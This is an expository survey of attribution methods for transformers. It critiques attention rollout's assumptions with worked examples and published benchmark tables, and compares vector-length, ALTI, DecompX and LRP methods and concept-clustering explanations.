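**All heads count equally.** Suppose two heads both send all of token i's attention to token j, but one adds j's content and the other subtracts it. The contributions cancel and token i doesn't change, yet rollout still attributes half of it to token j. Something similar happens in trained models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines what makes a language model give a factual answer or a counterfactual one. The most active heads all attend to the same token, but some raise the score of the counterfactual answer and others lower it. Two heads account for about 70% of the total push towards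 the factual answer. *GMAR* (2025) objects more generally that averaging dilutes the distinct roles of heads, and proposes weighting each head by its gradients.

Attention rollout assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each attention block's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual share. They split the output of each block, including the residual connection and normalisation, into a vector from the token itself and a vector from all the other tokens. Their context-mixing ratio, the length of the second vector divided by the sum of the two lengths, averaged 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base, whereas rollout's rule implies 49% and 48%.

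Small differences compound over many layers. If all 12 layers of BERT-base had the average ratio, the path on which a token keeps its own content throughout would have a weight of 0.81¹², or about 8%. Under rollout's rule, its weight is about 0.03%. No other fixed share would solve the problem either, because the ratio ranged from 1% to 61% across tokens and layers.

The ratios are low mainly because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention produces, which could happen even if all tokens were alike. When tokens differ, their contributions can also cancel, which lowers the ratios further. For example, if a token divides its attention equally between two others that contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it receives nothing from them.

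Attention rollout assumes that all transmitted vectors have the same length. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) argues that explanations based only on attention ignore this length, which can vary between unlike tokens. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long, but rollout ranks it lower.

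Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested the last two assumptions by changing what rollout multiplies. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared the resulting token rankings with gradient-based importance scores:

| What the method multiplies across layers | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
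| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths of transmitted vectors, half-and-half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths of transmitted vectors, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The figures are average rank correlations with gradient scores. Each correction raised the correlation on all three tasks, and standard rollout's correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. However, gradient scores are not a ground truth, and the ones in this study are vector lengths, so they can't show whether a token counted for or against the answer.

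**Rollout leaves out negative contributions.** Its matrices have no negative entries, so it can't show that one token suppresses another or lowers the score of an answer. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps the signs of contributions. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marks the elephant as supporting the class "tusker" and the zebra as counting against it. For the class "zebra", the signs reverse.

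Su and Luo tested faithfulness by removing image patches in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and measuring the difference in how well the model's performance held up. Higher scores are better:

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes per image | COCO, two classes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| AGCAM (gradient-based, positive contributions only) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
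| BiCAM (positive and negative contributions) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout's low scores on images with two classes don't provide strong evidence against the assumption, because AGCAM makes the same assumption and does almost as well as BiCAM. Most of the gap probably arises because rollout gives the same map for an image whichever class the user asks about. BiCAM's signs refer to a class's score, so they don't show whether attention made two patches more or less alike.

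**Content doesn't change on the way.** Suppose that two successive layers have attention matrices A_1 and A_2 and value-output matrices W_1 and W_2. The content that attention moves in both layers is

A_2 A_1 X W_1 W_2

Rollout keeps A_2 A_1 and leaves out W_1 W_2. If the first head writes only into coordinates that the second head does not read, W_1 W_2 is zero and no information passes along the path, however large the attention weights are. More often, a head passes on some of a token's properties and drops others. When tokens differ, the dropped properties may be the ones that distinguish them.

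Rollout also treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the tokens. An induction head, for example, uses information from an earlier head to determine where to attend. That information affects the induction head's attention scores rather than passing through its value-output matrix, and rollout has no term for this effect.

### The two-token swap

The sign problem is easiest to see when two tokens each attend only to the other:

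A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so Â = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

All the entries of the rollout matrix are 1/2. Suppose the tokens start at x = (3, 1), so that the first token attends to a value of 1 and the second to a value of 3. The result depends on what the layer does with the attended values:

| What the layer does | Tokens after the update | Rollout matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the attended value | (4, 4) | All entries 1/2 |
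| Adds half of it | (3.5, 2.5) | All entries 1/2 |
| Subtracts it | (2, −2) | All entries 1/2 |

Applying the rollout matrix to x gives (2, 2), which is correct up to scale only in the first row. In the third row, the update removes what the tokens have in common and doubles the difference between them, so the same rollout matrix describes opposite outcomes. Softmax can't produce weights of exactly 0 and 1, but it can come very close.

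Adding layers doesn't help, because once all the rows of a rollout matrix are identical, each new row is a weighted average of those rows and equals them. Rollout can therefore represent tokens losing all their differences, but not regaining them. If the subtracting layer runs a second time, for example, the tokens move to (4, −4), while rollout's entries stay at 1/2.

### Why deep rollouts have nearly identical rows

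The swap is an extreme case, but rollout matrices in deep networks also tend towards identical rows. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a quantity from the theory of random processes:

κ(R) = ½ max ‖r_i − r_k‖₁

Here r_i and r_k are two rows of R, and the maximum is over all pairs of rows. The coefficient is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other, for the pair of rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap. In the two-layer example, the rows (0.59, 0.41) and (0.31, 0.69) have a coefficient of 0.28.

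The coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the coefficients. The two layers in the example have coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4, so the coefficient of their product is at most 0.28. With more than two tokens, the coefficient of the product is usually smaller than this limit. Without a mask, softmax weights are all positive, so every layer has a coefficient below 1 and the limit falls with each layer. The limit doesn't have to approach zero, since the layers' coefficients could get closer and closer to 1.

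Biccari and colleagues apply a classical result to show what a small coefficient implies. For d tokens, the absolute differences between any row and the average row add up to at most

2 × (d − 1)/d × κ(R)

If κ(R) is small, every row of R is close to the average row. Rollout then assigns nearly the same mixture of inputs to every token, so it contains almost no information about which token received which inputs.

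The team trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. Differences in the rollout matrix nearly disappeared in the deeper models. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models' accuracy showed no visible matching change, and they still explained between about 68% and 70% of the variation in age.

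The average row can still contain information, because it can give some variables more weight than others. It was almost uniform in untrained models and about eight times further from uniform in trained ones. Biccari and colleagues used it to rank the variables and compared the ranking with that of GradientExplainer, which approximates SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the inputs.

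On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth. Two random lists would share about 8%. Across all 72 variables, however, the correlation between the rankings was close to zero. The agreement at the top comes from only one group of patients and three training runs per depth. The researchers say they use rollout "not as a causal explanation or faithful attribution of the complete Transformer".

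Rola reports a similar contrast in DINOv2-L, a vision model with 24 layers. Its rollout, averaged over 512 images, has a coefficient of 0.0022. If rollout described the whole computation, all the patches would end up with nearly the same representation. But other researchers use DINOv2's patch representations to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. Rola infers from these uses that the representations didn't collapse, but didn't measure their similarity directly.

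Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, so the rollouts of single images may be less uniform. Still, Rola's upper limit for single images is also low in DINOv2-L, averaging 0.065. For the two smaller DINOv2 models, the limits average 0.44 and 0.36, too high to show whether single-image rollouts have nearly identical rows.

Rola attributes the discrepancy to the parts of the network that rollout omits, which in DINOv2 include learned factors that scale each layer's contribution. The half-and-half rule alone can make a large difference. Suppose each of 24 attention matrices has a coefficient of 0.5. Mixing each matrix equally with the identity limits the coefficient to 0.75 per layer and 0.75²⁴, or about 0.001, overall. If attention instead supplies 20% and the residual connection 80%, the limits are 0.9 per layer and about 0.08 overall.

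### Special tokens and attention sinks

A few tokens can dominate a rollout without contributing much content. The first token of a text and the separators between sentences can both act as attention sinks. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token.

In models that generate text, the causal mask can make rollout overstate the first token's influence. The first token can attend only to itself, so in a rollout its content never mixes with anything else, while every later token takes in some of it at every layer. If each later token gives 50% of its attention to the first, then 25% of its weight goes to the first token in each layer after the half-and-half mix with the residual connection. After 12 layers, only 0.75¹², or about 3%, of a later token's weight is left for all the other tokens. Rollout assigns the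 remaining 97% to the first token, even if the vector that token transmits is close to zero.

Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this bias towards early tokens. They tested their methods only on models without such a mask, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before using rollout on models that have one.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollouts for three generative models and three models without a causal mask, including Llama 3.2-3B and BERT. In all six, the weight concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences were hard to tell apart. To make the rest visible, the researchers set to zero every entry more than three standard deviations above its row's mean. The evidence is a visual comparison of two texts, but it is what we would expect if sinks dominated the product.

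Special tokens also affect the Dobrushin coefficient. DINOv2 has a class token and four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Its designers added registers because vision transformers otherwise tend to store information about the whole image in a few patches. Rola averaged each layer's attention over heads and images, then recalculated the coefficient without comparisons involving a given token. In about half the layers of each model, the token with the largest effect was a register or the class token, and leaving it out lowered the coefficient by as much as 0.16. In the other layers it was an ordinary patch, and the reduction was typically about 0.001. The coefficient can therefore reflect one special token more than how attention mixes the image.

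One remedy is to delete the special tokens from the attention matrices and rescale the rows. Rola does this for some tests, but notes that it creates a different mixing process, so the results may not apply to the original. Deleting a register that carries information from one patch to another removes a real connection, while keeping a sink that transmits almost nothing hides the connections between other tokens. Attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

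### Rollout as a diagnostic of routing

Biccari and colleagues defend rollout for a more modest use, which is tracing the routes that attention makes available. For a model with a fixed mask, an exact zero in the rollout matrix proves that no information from that input token can have reached that position, because the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation process each token separately and can't move information between tokens. Small positive entries are much less informative, because a token with a tiny weight may transmit a very long vector.

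In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) argue that an explanation tends to be more faithful if it is based on the parts of a model that route information during the forward pass, the calculation that produces the prediction. Rollout uses the attention matrices, whereas Grad-CAM, a common alternative, estimates importance from gradients and a layer's activations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the model itself doesn't calculate the head averages and matrix products that rollout uses.

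One study tested rollout on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. Its deletion test sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a few at a time, and averages the probability the model still gives to its original prediction. A low score means the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the prediction. A small vision transformer explained with rollout scored 0.21, compared with 0.43 to 0.53 for three other networks explained with Grad-CAM.

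Comparing different networks can't separate the explanation from the model, so the tests of several explanations on the same transformer are more useful. The table also includes MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects:

| Explanation of the vision transformer | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | not reported |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.37 | 0.86 |
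| Rollout | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| RISE | 0.09 | 0.66 |

On wafer maps, a random order scored 0.48, so rollout clearly found relevant pixels and Grad-CAM did not. Multiplying the layers also worked better than using the last layer alone. But RISE, which treats the model as a black box, did better still. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the model's confidence changes. A faithful explanation therefore did not require access to the attention matrices, although rollout takes much less compute because it runs the model only once.

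Rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM also depended on how the researchers deleted pixels. When they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose from 0.22 to 0.69 in the training run they used for this comparison. With blurring, Grad-CAM on one of the other networks scored 0.56. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the model to recognise, which would penalise maps that pinpoint the defect.

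On MVTec AD, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings of network and explanation, yet its maps overlapped most with the defects. The overlap was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. An engineer judging the maps by eye would probably have preferred rollout despite its deletion score.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) blocked attention to the selected patches instead of zeroing or blurring them, which removes the patches from the model's computation. They tested seven kinds of explanation on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Rollout scored 0.41 in the deletion test, where lower is better, compared with 0.51 for a random order. Attention in the last layer also scored 0.41, so multiplying across layers brought no benefit here, unlike on the wafer maps. GMAR, which is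 meant to correct rollout's equal treatment of heads, did no better than rollout.

The best methods, Grad-CAM and a version of rollout that includes gradients, scored 0.34. Both explain the score of a particular class, so they have information that plain rollout lacks. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged these methods' maps over all classes to make the comparison fairer, the gradient version of rollout scored 0.41 and Grad-CAM 0.48. They describe plain rollout as "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified", and its results fit that description. But the model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

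## Attribution methods that follow the transmitted values

Several later methods include the value-output matrix W, which rollout omits, and measure what each token transmits. This removes some of rollout's errors, but many of these methods still lose the sign of a contribution. One also scores contributions by their similarity to a layer's output.

### The length of the transmitted vector

In the update X + AXW, token j adds the vector A_ij x_j W to token i. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using the length of this vector in place of the attention weight A_ij. With several heads, they sum the vectors from all heads before measuring the length. If one head adds a vector and another subtracts the same vector, the two therefore cancel out, as they do in the model.

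The team applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, one of BERT's attention sinks, transmitted short vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the idea that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to add. Common words also transmitted shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention.

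In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention weights and vector lengths to find the source word that corresponds to each translated word. Compared with human annotations, attention weights had an error rate of 29.8% in their best layer, and vector lengths 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. But this comparison tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the annotators pair words with the same meaning, and a score does well if it links similar words too.

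The same team's 2021 work added the residual connection and the normalisation to the analysis. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Treating the standard deviation of the full sum as fixed makes this step linear, so it can be applied to each token's contribution separately.

GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, also includes the second normalisation, which follows the feed-forward block, but omits the block itself. It multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. On the three classification tasks where standard rollout's correlation with gradient scores was close to zero or negative, GlobEnc's correlation was 0.72 to 0.78. A version with only the first normalisation did about as badly as rollout, at −0.21 to 0.08. Including more of the model therefore doesn't necessarily improve an explanation, because the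 result can depend on where the calculation stops.

### ALTI and opposing contributions

A length says nothing about direction, and a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it. For these reasons, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced ALTI, which scores a contribution by how close it is to the output of the attention block:

d_ij = ‖y_i − t_ij‖₁

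c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

Here t_ij is what token j contributes to token i, including the residual connection and normalisation, y_i is the output, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of scores across layers.

In the two-token swap with subtraction, the first token's output is 2, the sum of contributions of 3 and −1. Their distances from the output are 1 and 3. Since the output has a length of 2, the scores before division are max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 and max(0, 2 − 3) = 0. The contribution of −1 gets no credit, although it lowered the output from 3 to 2.

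| Contributions | Output | Shares by length | Shares by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 75% and 25% | 100% and 0% |
| 5 and −3 | 2 | 62.5% and 37.5% | Undefined, since both scores are 0 |

Lengths keep the size of the opposing contribution but lose its sign, so the first two rows look the same. The third row shows that ALTI can also give a contribution a lower score for being too large. In one dimension, the score rises until the contribution equals the output, then falls, reaching zero at twice the output. With hundreds of coordinates, the scores are unlikely to all be zero at once.

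The second token in the swap ends at −2, with contributions of 1 from itself and −3 from the first token. ALTI again assigns all the credit to the first token, so its matrix has two identical rows, like rollout's, although the tokens now have opposite signs. Using the lengths of the contributions also produces identical rows, with 75% for the first token and 25% for the second.

ALTI doesn't compare two tokens directly, but it may still favour links between similar ones. When each coordinate of a contribution is smaller in magnitude than the output's, the score before division is the sum of the coordinates' magnitudes, with a minus sign for those whose sign differs from the output's. In BERT, most of the output comes from the token's own old representation, so contributions that point the same way as that representation will tend to score well, and those that oppose it will tend to score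 zero. This is an inference from the formula and the residual shares that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, and it has not been tested directly.

Despite this, ALTI did well in deletion tests. The table shows the average drop in BERT's probability for its predicted class after the highest-ranked tokens were removed. A larger drop is better.

| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Subject-verb agreement |
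|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| GlobEnc | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| ALTI | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. In a separate comparison on SST-2, replacing lengths with closeness to the output raised the score from 0.13 to 0.30, even with the ordinary measure of distance, so direction clearly matters. But a deletion test mostly checks the highest-ranked tokens, so it would rarely reveal a token that wrongly scores zero.

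### Carrying the vectors through the model

The loss of sign isn't inevitable. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid it by not reducing each contribution to a single number until the end. They write every representation as a sum of vectors, one for each input token:

x_i = Σ_k x_i←k

For one head, leaving out normalisation, the attention update for each part is

x_i←k + Σ_j A_ij x_j←k W

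In the subtracting swap, the first token's value after two layers is 4, made up of 6 from its own input and −2 from the other token's. DecompX would recover both numbers, but for each token it has to store one vector per input token.

DecompX also follows these parts through the feed-forward blocks and the final classifier. It ends with a signed score for each input token and each class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's own score for it. In tests on a fine-tuned BERT, Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class:

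| Method | SST-2 | MNLI (inference) | QNLI (question answering) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| ALTI | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| DecompX | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

When the researchers kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell by just 2.6 percentage points, from 92.9%.

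Part of this advantage comes from using the classifier to target a specific class, which GlobEnc and ALTI can't do. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the learned constants. But carrying vectors also helped by itself, since a version of DecompX without any of these three components still outperformed GlobEnc.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

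Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction. It starts with the model's score for an answer and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

relevance of input i = (contribution of i / output) × relevance of the output

If contributions of 3 and −1 produce an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. These keep the signs of the contributions and still add up to 2.

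Relevance scores are hard to read as shares when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 give an output of 0.1. If that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 30 and −29. LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable, which absorbs a little of the relevance.

Attention is harder because the layer multiplies the attention weights by the transmitted vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced the version of LRP now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constant and sends all the relevance through the transmitted vectors. It also treats the standard deviation in the normalisation step as constant.

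*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead sends half the relevance to the transmitted vectors and half to the attention weights. The second half passes back through softmax to the scores, then splits equally between the queries and keys. A token can therefore get credit for attracting attention as well as for what it transmits. In a feed-forward block, AttnLRP applies the linear rule to the two linear maps and passes relevance unchanged through the non-linear step between them.

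| Method | Keeps the sign | How it combines layers | Attention weights | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | No | Multiplies matrices of lengths | Fixed | Leaves them out |
| ALTI | No | Multiplies matrices of closeness scores | Fixed | Leaves them out |
| DecompX | Yes | Carries one vector per input token | Fixed | Approximates them |
| CP-LRP | Yes | Passes relevance backwards | Fixed | Included in full implementations |
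| AttnLRP | Yes | Passes relevance backwards | Receive relevance | Passes relevance through |

### Comparisons since 2025

Most of the tests above used BERT, and no single method is best across newer comparisons. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested six models on subject-verb agreement. From a dataset of about 29,000 sentences, they used those where the model chose the correct verb form, and explained the difference between its scores for the singular and plural forms. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens in the four generative models.

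| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP with fixed attention | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 59.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit divides the model's score among the outputs of its layers, then uses ALTI-style matrices to trace the attention part back to the input. It performed best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP performed best on Llama. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, because the two models have mostly similar components. A ranking of methods on one family of models may therefore not hold for another.

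They also tested whether the sign of the relevance separates the subject from all other tokens, assuming that only the subject should get positive relevance. Every signed method based on LRP did worse than random guessing. The researchers concluded that this assumption is wrong, since other words can also support the correct verb form. Still, a method that keeps signs needs a separate check that those signs are meaningful.

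The study left out rollout because earlier work had found it inferior. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) included it, but only on BERT. The researchers compared each method with leave-one-out, a test like blank-out that masks one token at a time. They also removed tokens cumulatively, from most to least important and in reverse, and measured the gap between the two results. Higher values are better in every column.

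| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout did far worse than both versions of LRP. The formula that You and colleagues give for rollout has no residual connection, so their version may be weaker than the standard one. Leave-one-out isn't a perfect reference, since both versions of LRP beat it on the deletion gap. This is probably because reviews often express the same opinion several times, so removing any single word changes little.

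Comparisons on larger models also favour LRP over gradients, but they don't settle which version of LRP is best. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of large language models and found that AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed comparably. In one case, an instruction ruled out commas, and both methods gave more weight to the words stating this constraint than the gradient method did.

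Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that existing LRP methods for transformers discard the relevance that belongs to a token's position. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, AttnLRP scored 0.365 in a test that adds tokens in order of importance, where higher is better. Positional relevance alone scored 0.374, and the two together scored 0.377. The differences are small, but position alone did as well as everything AttnLRP had counted. An explanation that ignores position would miss part of why a head links two tokens with different content. However, the new method sums only positive relevance at the end, so it loses the sign of the relevance.

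A worse map can also score higher on a benchmark. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, studied models that combine information from different sources, such as images and text. (This is what they mean by "heterogenous", which is unrelated to heterophily.) They turned heat maps from an object detector into outlines of objects and compared these with the true outlines. Adding a step that they regard as noise raised the average precision from 11.6 to 13.2. With a lower threshold for drawing the outlines, the same step reduced it from 8.9 to 7.3. They preferred the lower threshold because, judging by eye, its outlines looked more like the original heat maps.

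These comparisons are direct evidence that following the transmitted values usually beats rollout. The claim that it helps most when tokens differ is still an inference.

### Why a token received attention

Methods that hold the attention weights fixed can explain what a token transmitted, but not why another token attended to it. In the sequence A B C A, for example, the induction head attends to B because of the first A, but DecompX and CP-LRP assign the first A no credit for directing that attention. Query-key attributions address this gap for individual heads.

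AttnLRP tries to include the attention weights in the same calculation as the transmitted values, but its results depend on how the computation is written. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication. Multiplying 2 and 3 first assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers, while multiplying 3 and 4 first assigns 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24. When two small attention networks without softmax computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's explanations for them had a correlation of only 0.79.

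The rule for softmax has a related problem. If r_j is the relevance that arrives at attention weight A_j, the score z_j behind it receives

z_j (r_j − A_j Σ_k r_k)

Suppose two tokens both have an attention score of 0, so each gets half the attention, and the relevance arriving at their attention weights is 1 and 0. Both scores then receive relevance of 0. If both scores were 2 instead, the attention weights and the model's output would be the same, but the scores would receive relevance of 1 and −1. A shared component in the attended representations can add such a constant to every score, so the explanation can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. This follows from the published formula, but how much it matters in trained models is an open question.

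You et al. found that skipping the softmax rule improved agreement with leave-one-out most in BERT's middle and later layers. They suggest that the rule's linear approximation is too local, because removing a token can change attention far more than a small perturbation would. An attribution method must therefore either leave out the reasons for attention or estimate them with a rule that can add errors.

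### Normalisation and feed-forward blocks

Cancellation also causes trouble wherever a method must approximate a non-linear step. For example, contributions of (3, −3) and (−1, 1) to a representation add up to (2, −2), which has a standard deviation of 2, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). If the method holds that standard deviation fixed, the two contributions become (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the second seems to oppose the first. But normalisation would turn (3, −3) alone into (1, −1) too. The second contribution only shortens the vector, so it has no effect once normalisation rescales the result.

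This partly justifies ALTI's treatment of opposing contributions in BERT, where normalisation comes straight after the residual connection. But most opposing vectors aren't exactly opposite, so they change the direction of the result as well as its length. Many newer models normalise only the input to each block, so even a change in length alone persists in the residual path and affects how much later layers can alter the representation.

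Signed methods can also miss opposing contributions in feed-forward blocks. DecompX replaces the non-linear function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the function's actual input and output. Suppose the function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two tokens contribute 1 and −3, their sum is −2 and the output is 0. The line is then flat, and DecompX assigns 0 to both tokens. Without the second token, the output would have been 1, so the explanation omits a token that suppressed the signal completely. LRP has the same problem, because an output of 0 that feeds only into linear steps has no relevance to pass back.

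## Explanations that group units by similarity

Attribution methods give every token, patch or feature its own score. Because hundreds of scores are hard to read, researchers often group these units into clusters and describe the clusters instead. They do this to name the concepts a model uses, to test fewer parts of an image, or to find modules among a network's neurons.

Methods that look for concepts or build image masks group parts by similarity, while methods that look for modules group parts that are strongly connected. When a computation joins unlike parts, these methods can split it across clusters or leave it out of the explanation.

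### Concepts as clusters of like examples

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which looks for the visual concepts behind a class such as "police van":

1. It cuts about 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. It resizes each segment, runs it through the classifier and records the activations in a late layer.
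3. It clusters the segments with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, and discards segments that are far from their centre.
4. It scores each cluster by the share of the class's images for which a small step towards the concept, in activation space, raises the class score.

The team applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. This mostly confirms that the clusters look coherent, which ACE is designed to ensure by clustering and discarding outliers. The deletion test is more informative about the model. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

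ACE does not record how concepts relate to each other. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this matters by placing examples of a class's top four concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these images, so arrangement seems to matter little for those classes. For just over half of the classes, it recognised more than 40%. It did worse on the remaining classes, perhaps because recognition depends on how the parts are arranged, although the images were also unnatural in other ways.

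Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) adapted GCExplainer from ACE. It applies k-means to a graph network's node representations after the last round of message passing. It displays a concept by showing the five nodes nearest to a cluster's centre and their neighbours up to n steps away. The team wanted to group "nodes of the same type, rather than neighbouring nodes", so the method doesn't assume that linked nodes are alike.

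The display can even show links between unlike nodes. The test graph BA-Shapes has 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random network, and each node is labeled as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as none of these. Four of the six edges in a house join nodes with different labels. With n = 2, the display shows the whole house.

To measure how much the clusters leave out, Magister and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the label from the cluster alone. They call its accuracy completeness:

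| Dataset | Completeness | Accuracy of the graph network |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BA-Community (two such graphs joined) | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The low score on BA-Community is a useful sign that the clusters miss much of what the network uses. But completeness depends only on the clusters, not the displayed neighbours, so a high score doesn't show which neighbours the network relied on, or how. On heterophilous graphs, k-means may also group a scammer with honest customers in one concept if averaging makes their representations similar, though this risk is untested.

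### Masks for vision transformers

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses clustering to save time. Like RISE, it tests masked versions of an image, but it takes the masks from the model instead of drawing them at random. In ViT-B/16, each patch's representation has 768 coordinates. The values of one coordinate across all patches form a coarse map of the image, which ViT-CX rescales to between 0 and 1 and uses as a mask.

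The method then merges masks with high cosine similarity, leaving 63 on average. It adds these masks together, weighting each by its effect on the class score, and corrects for some pixels appearing in more masks than others. The clusters are made of coordinates rather than patches, and two patches that look nothing alike can both be prominent in the same mask.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of clustering on DeiT-B, another vision transformer. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance, and the pointing test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object.

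| Masks | Number | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 70 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 86.9% | 1.2 |
| Unclustered | 768 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 85.5% | 8.2 |
| Random | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 75.1% | 77.8 |

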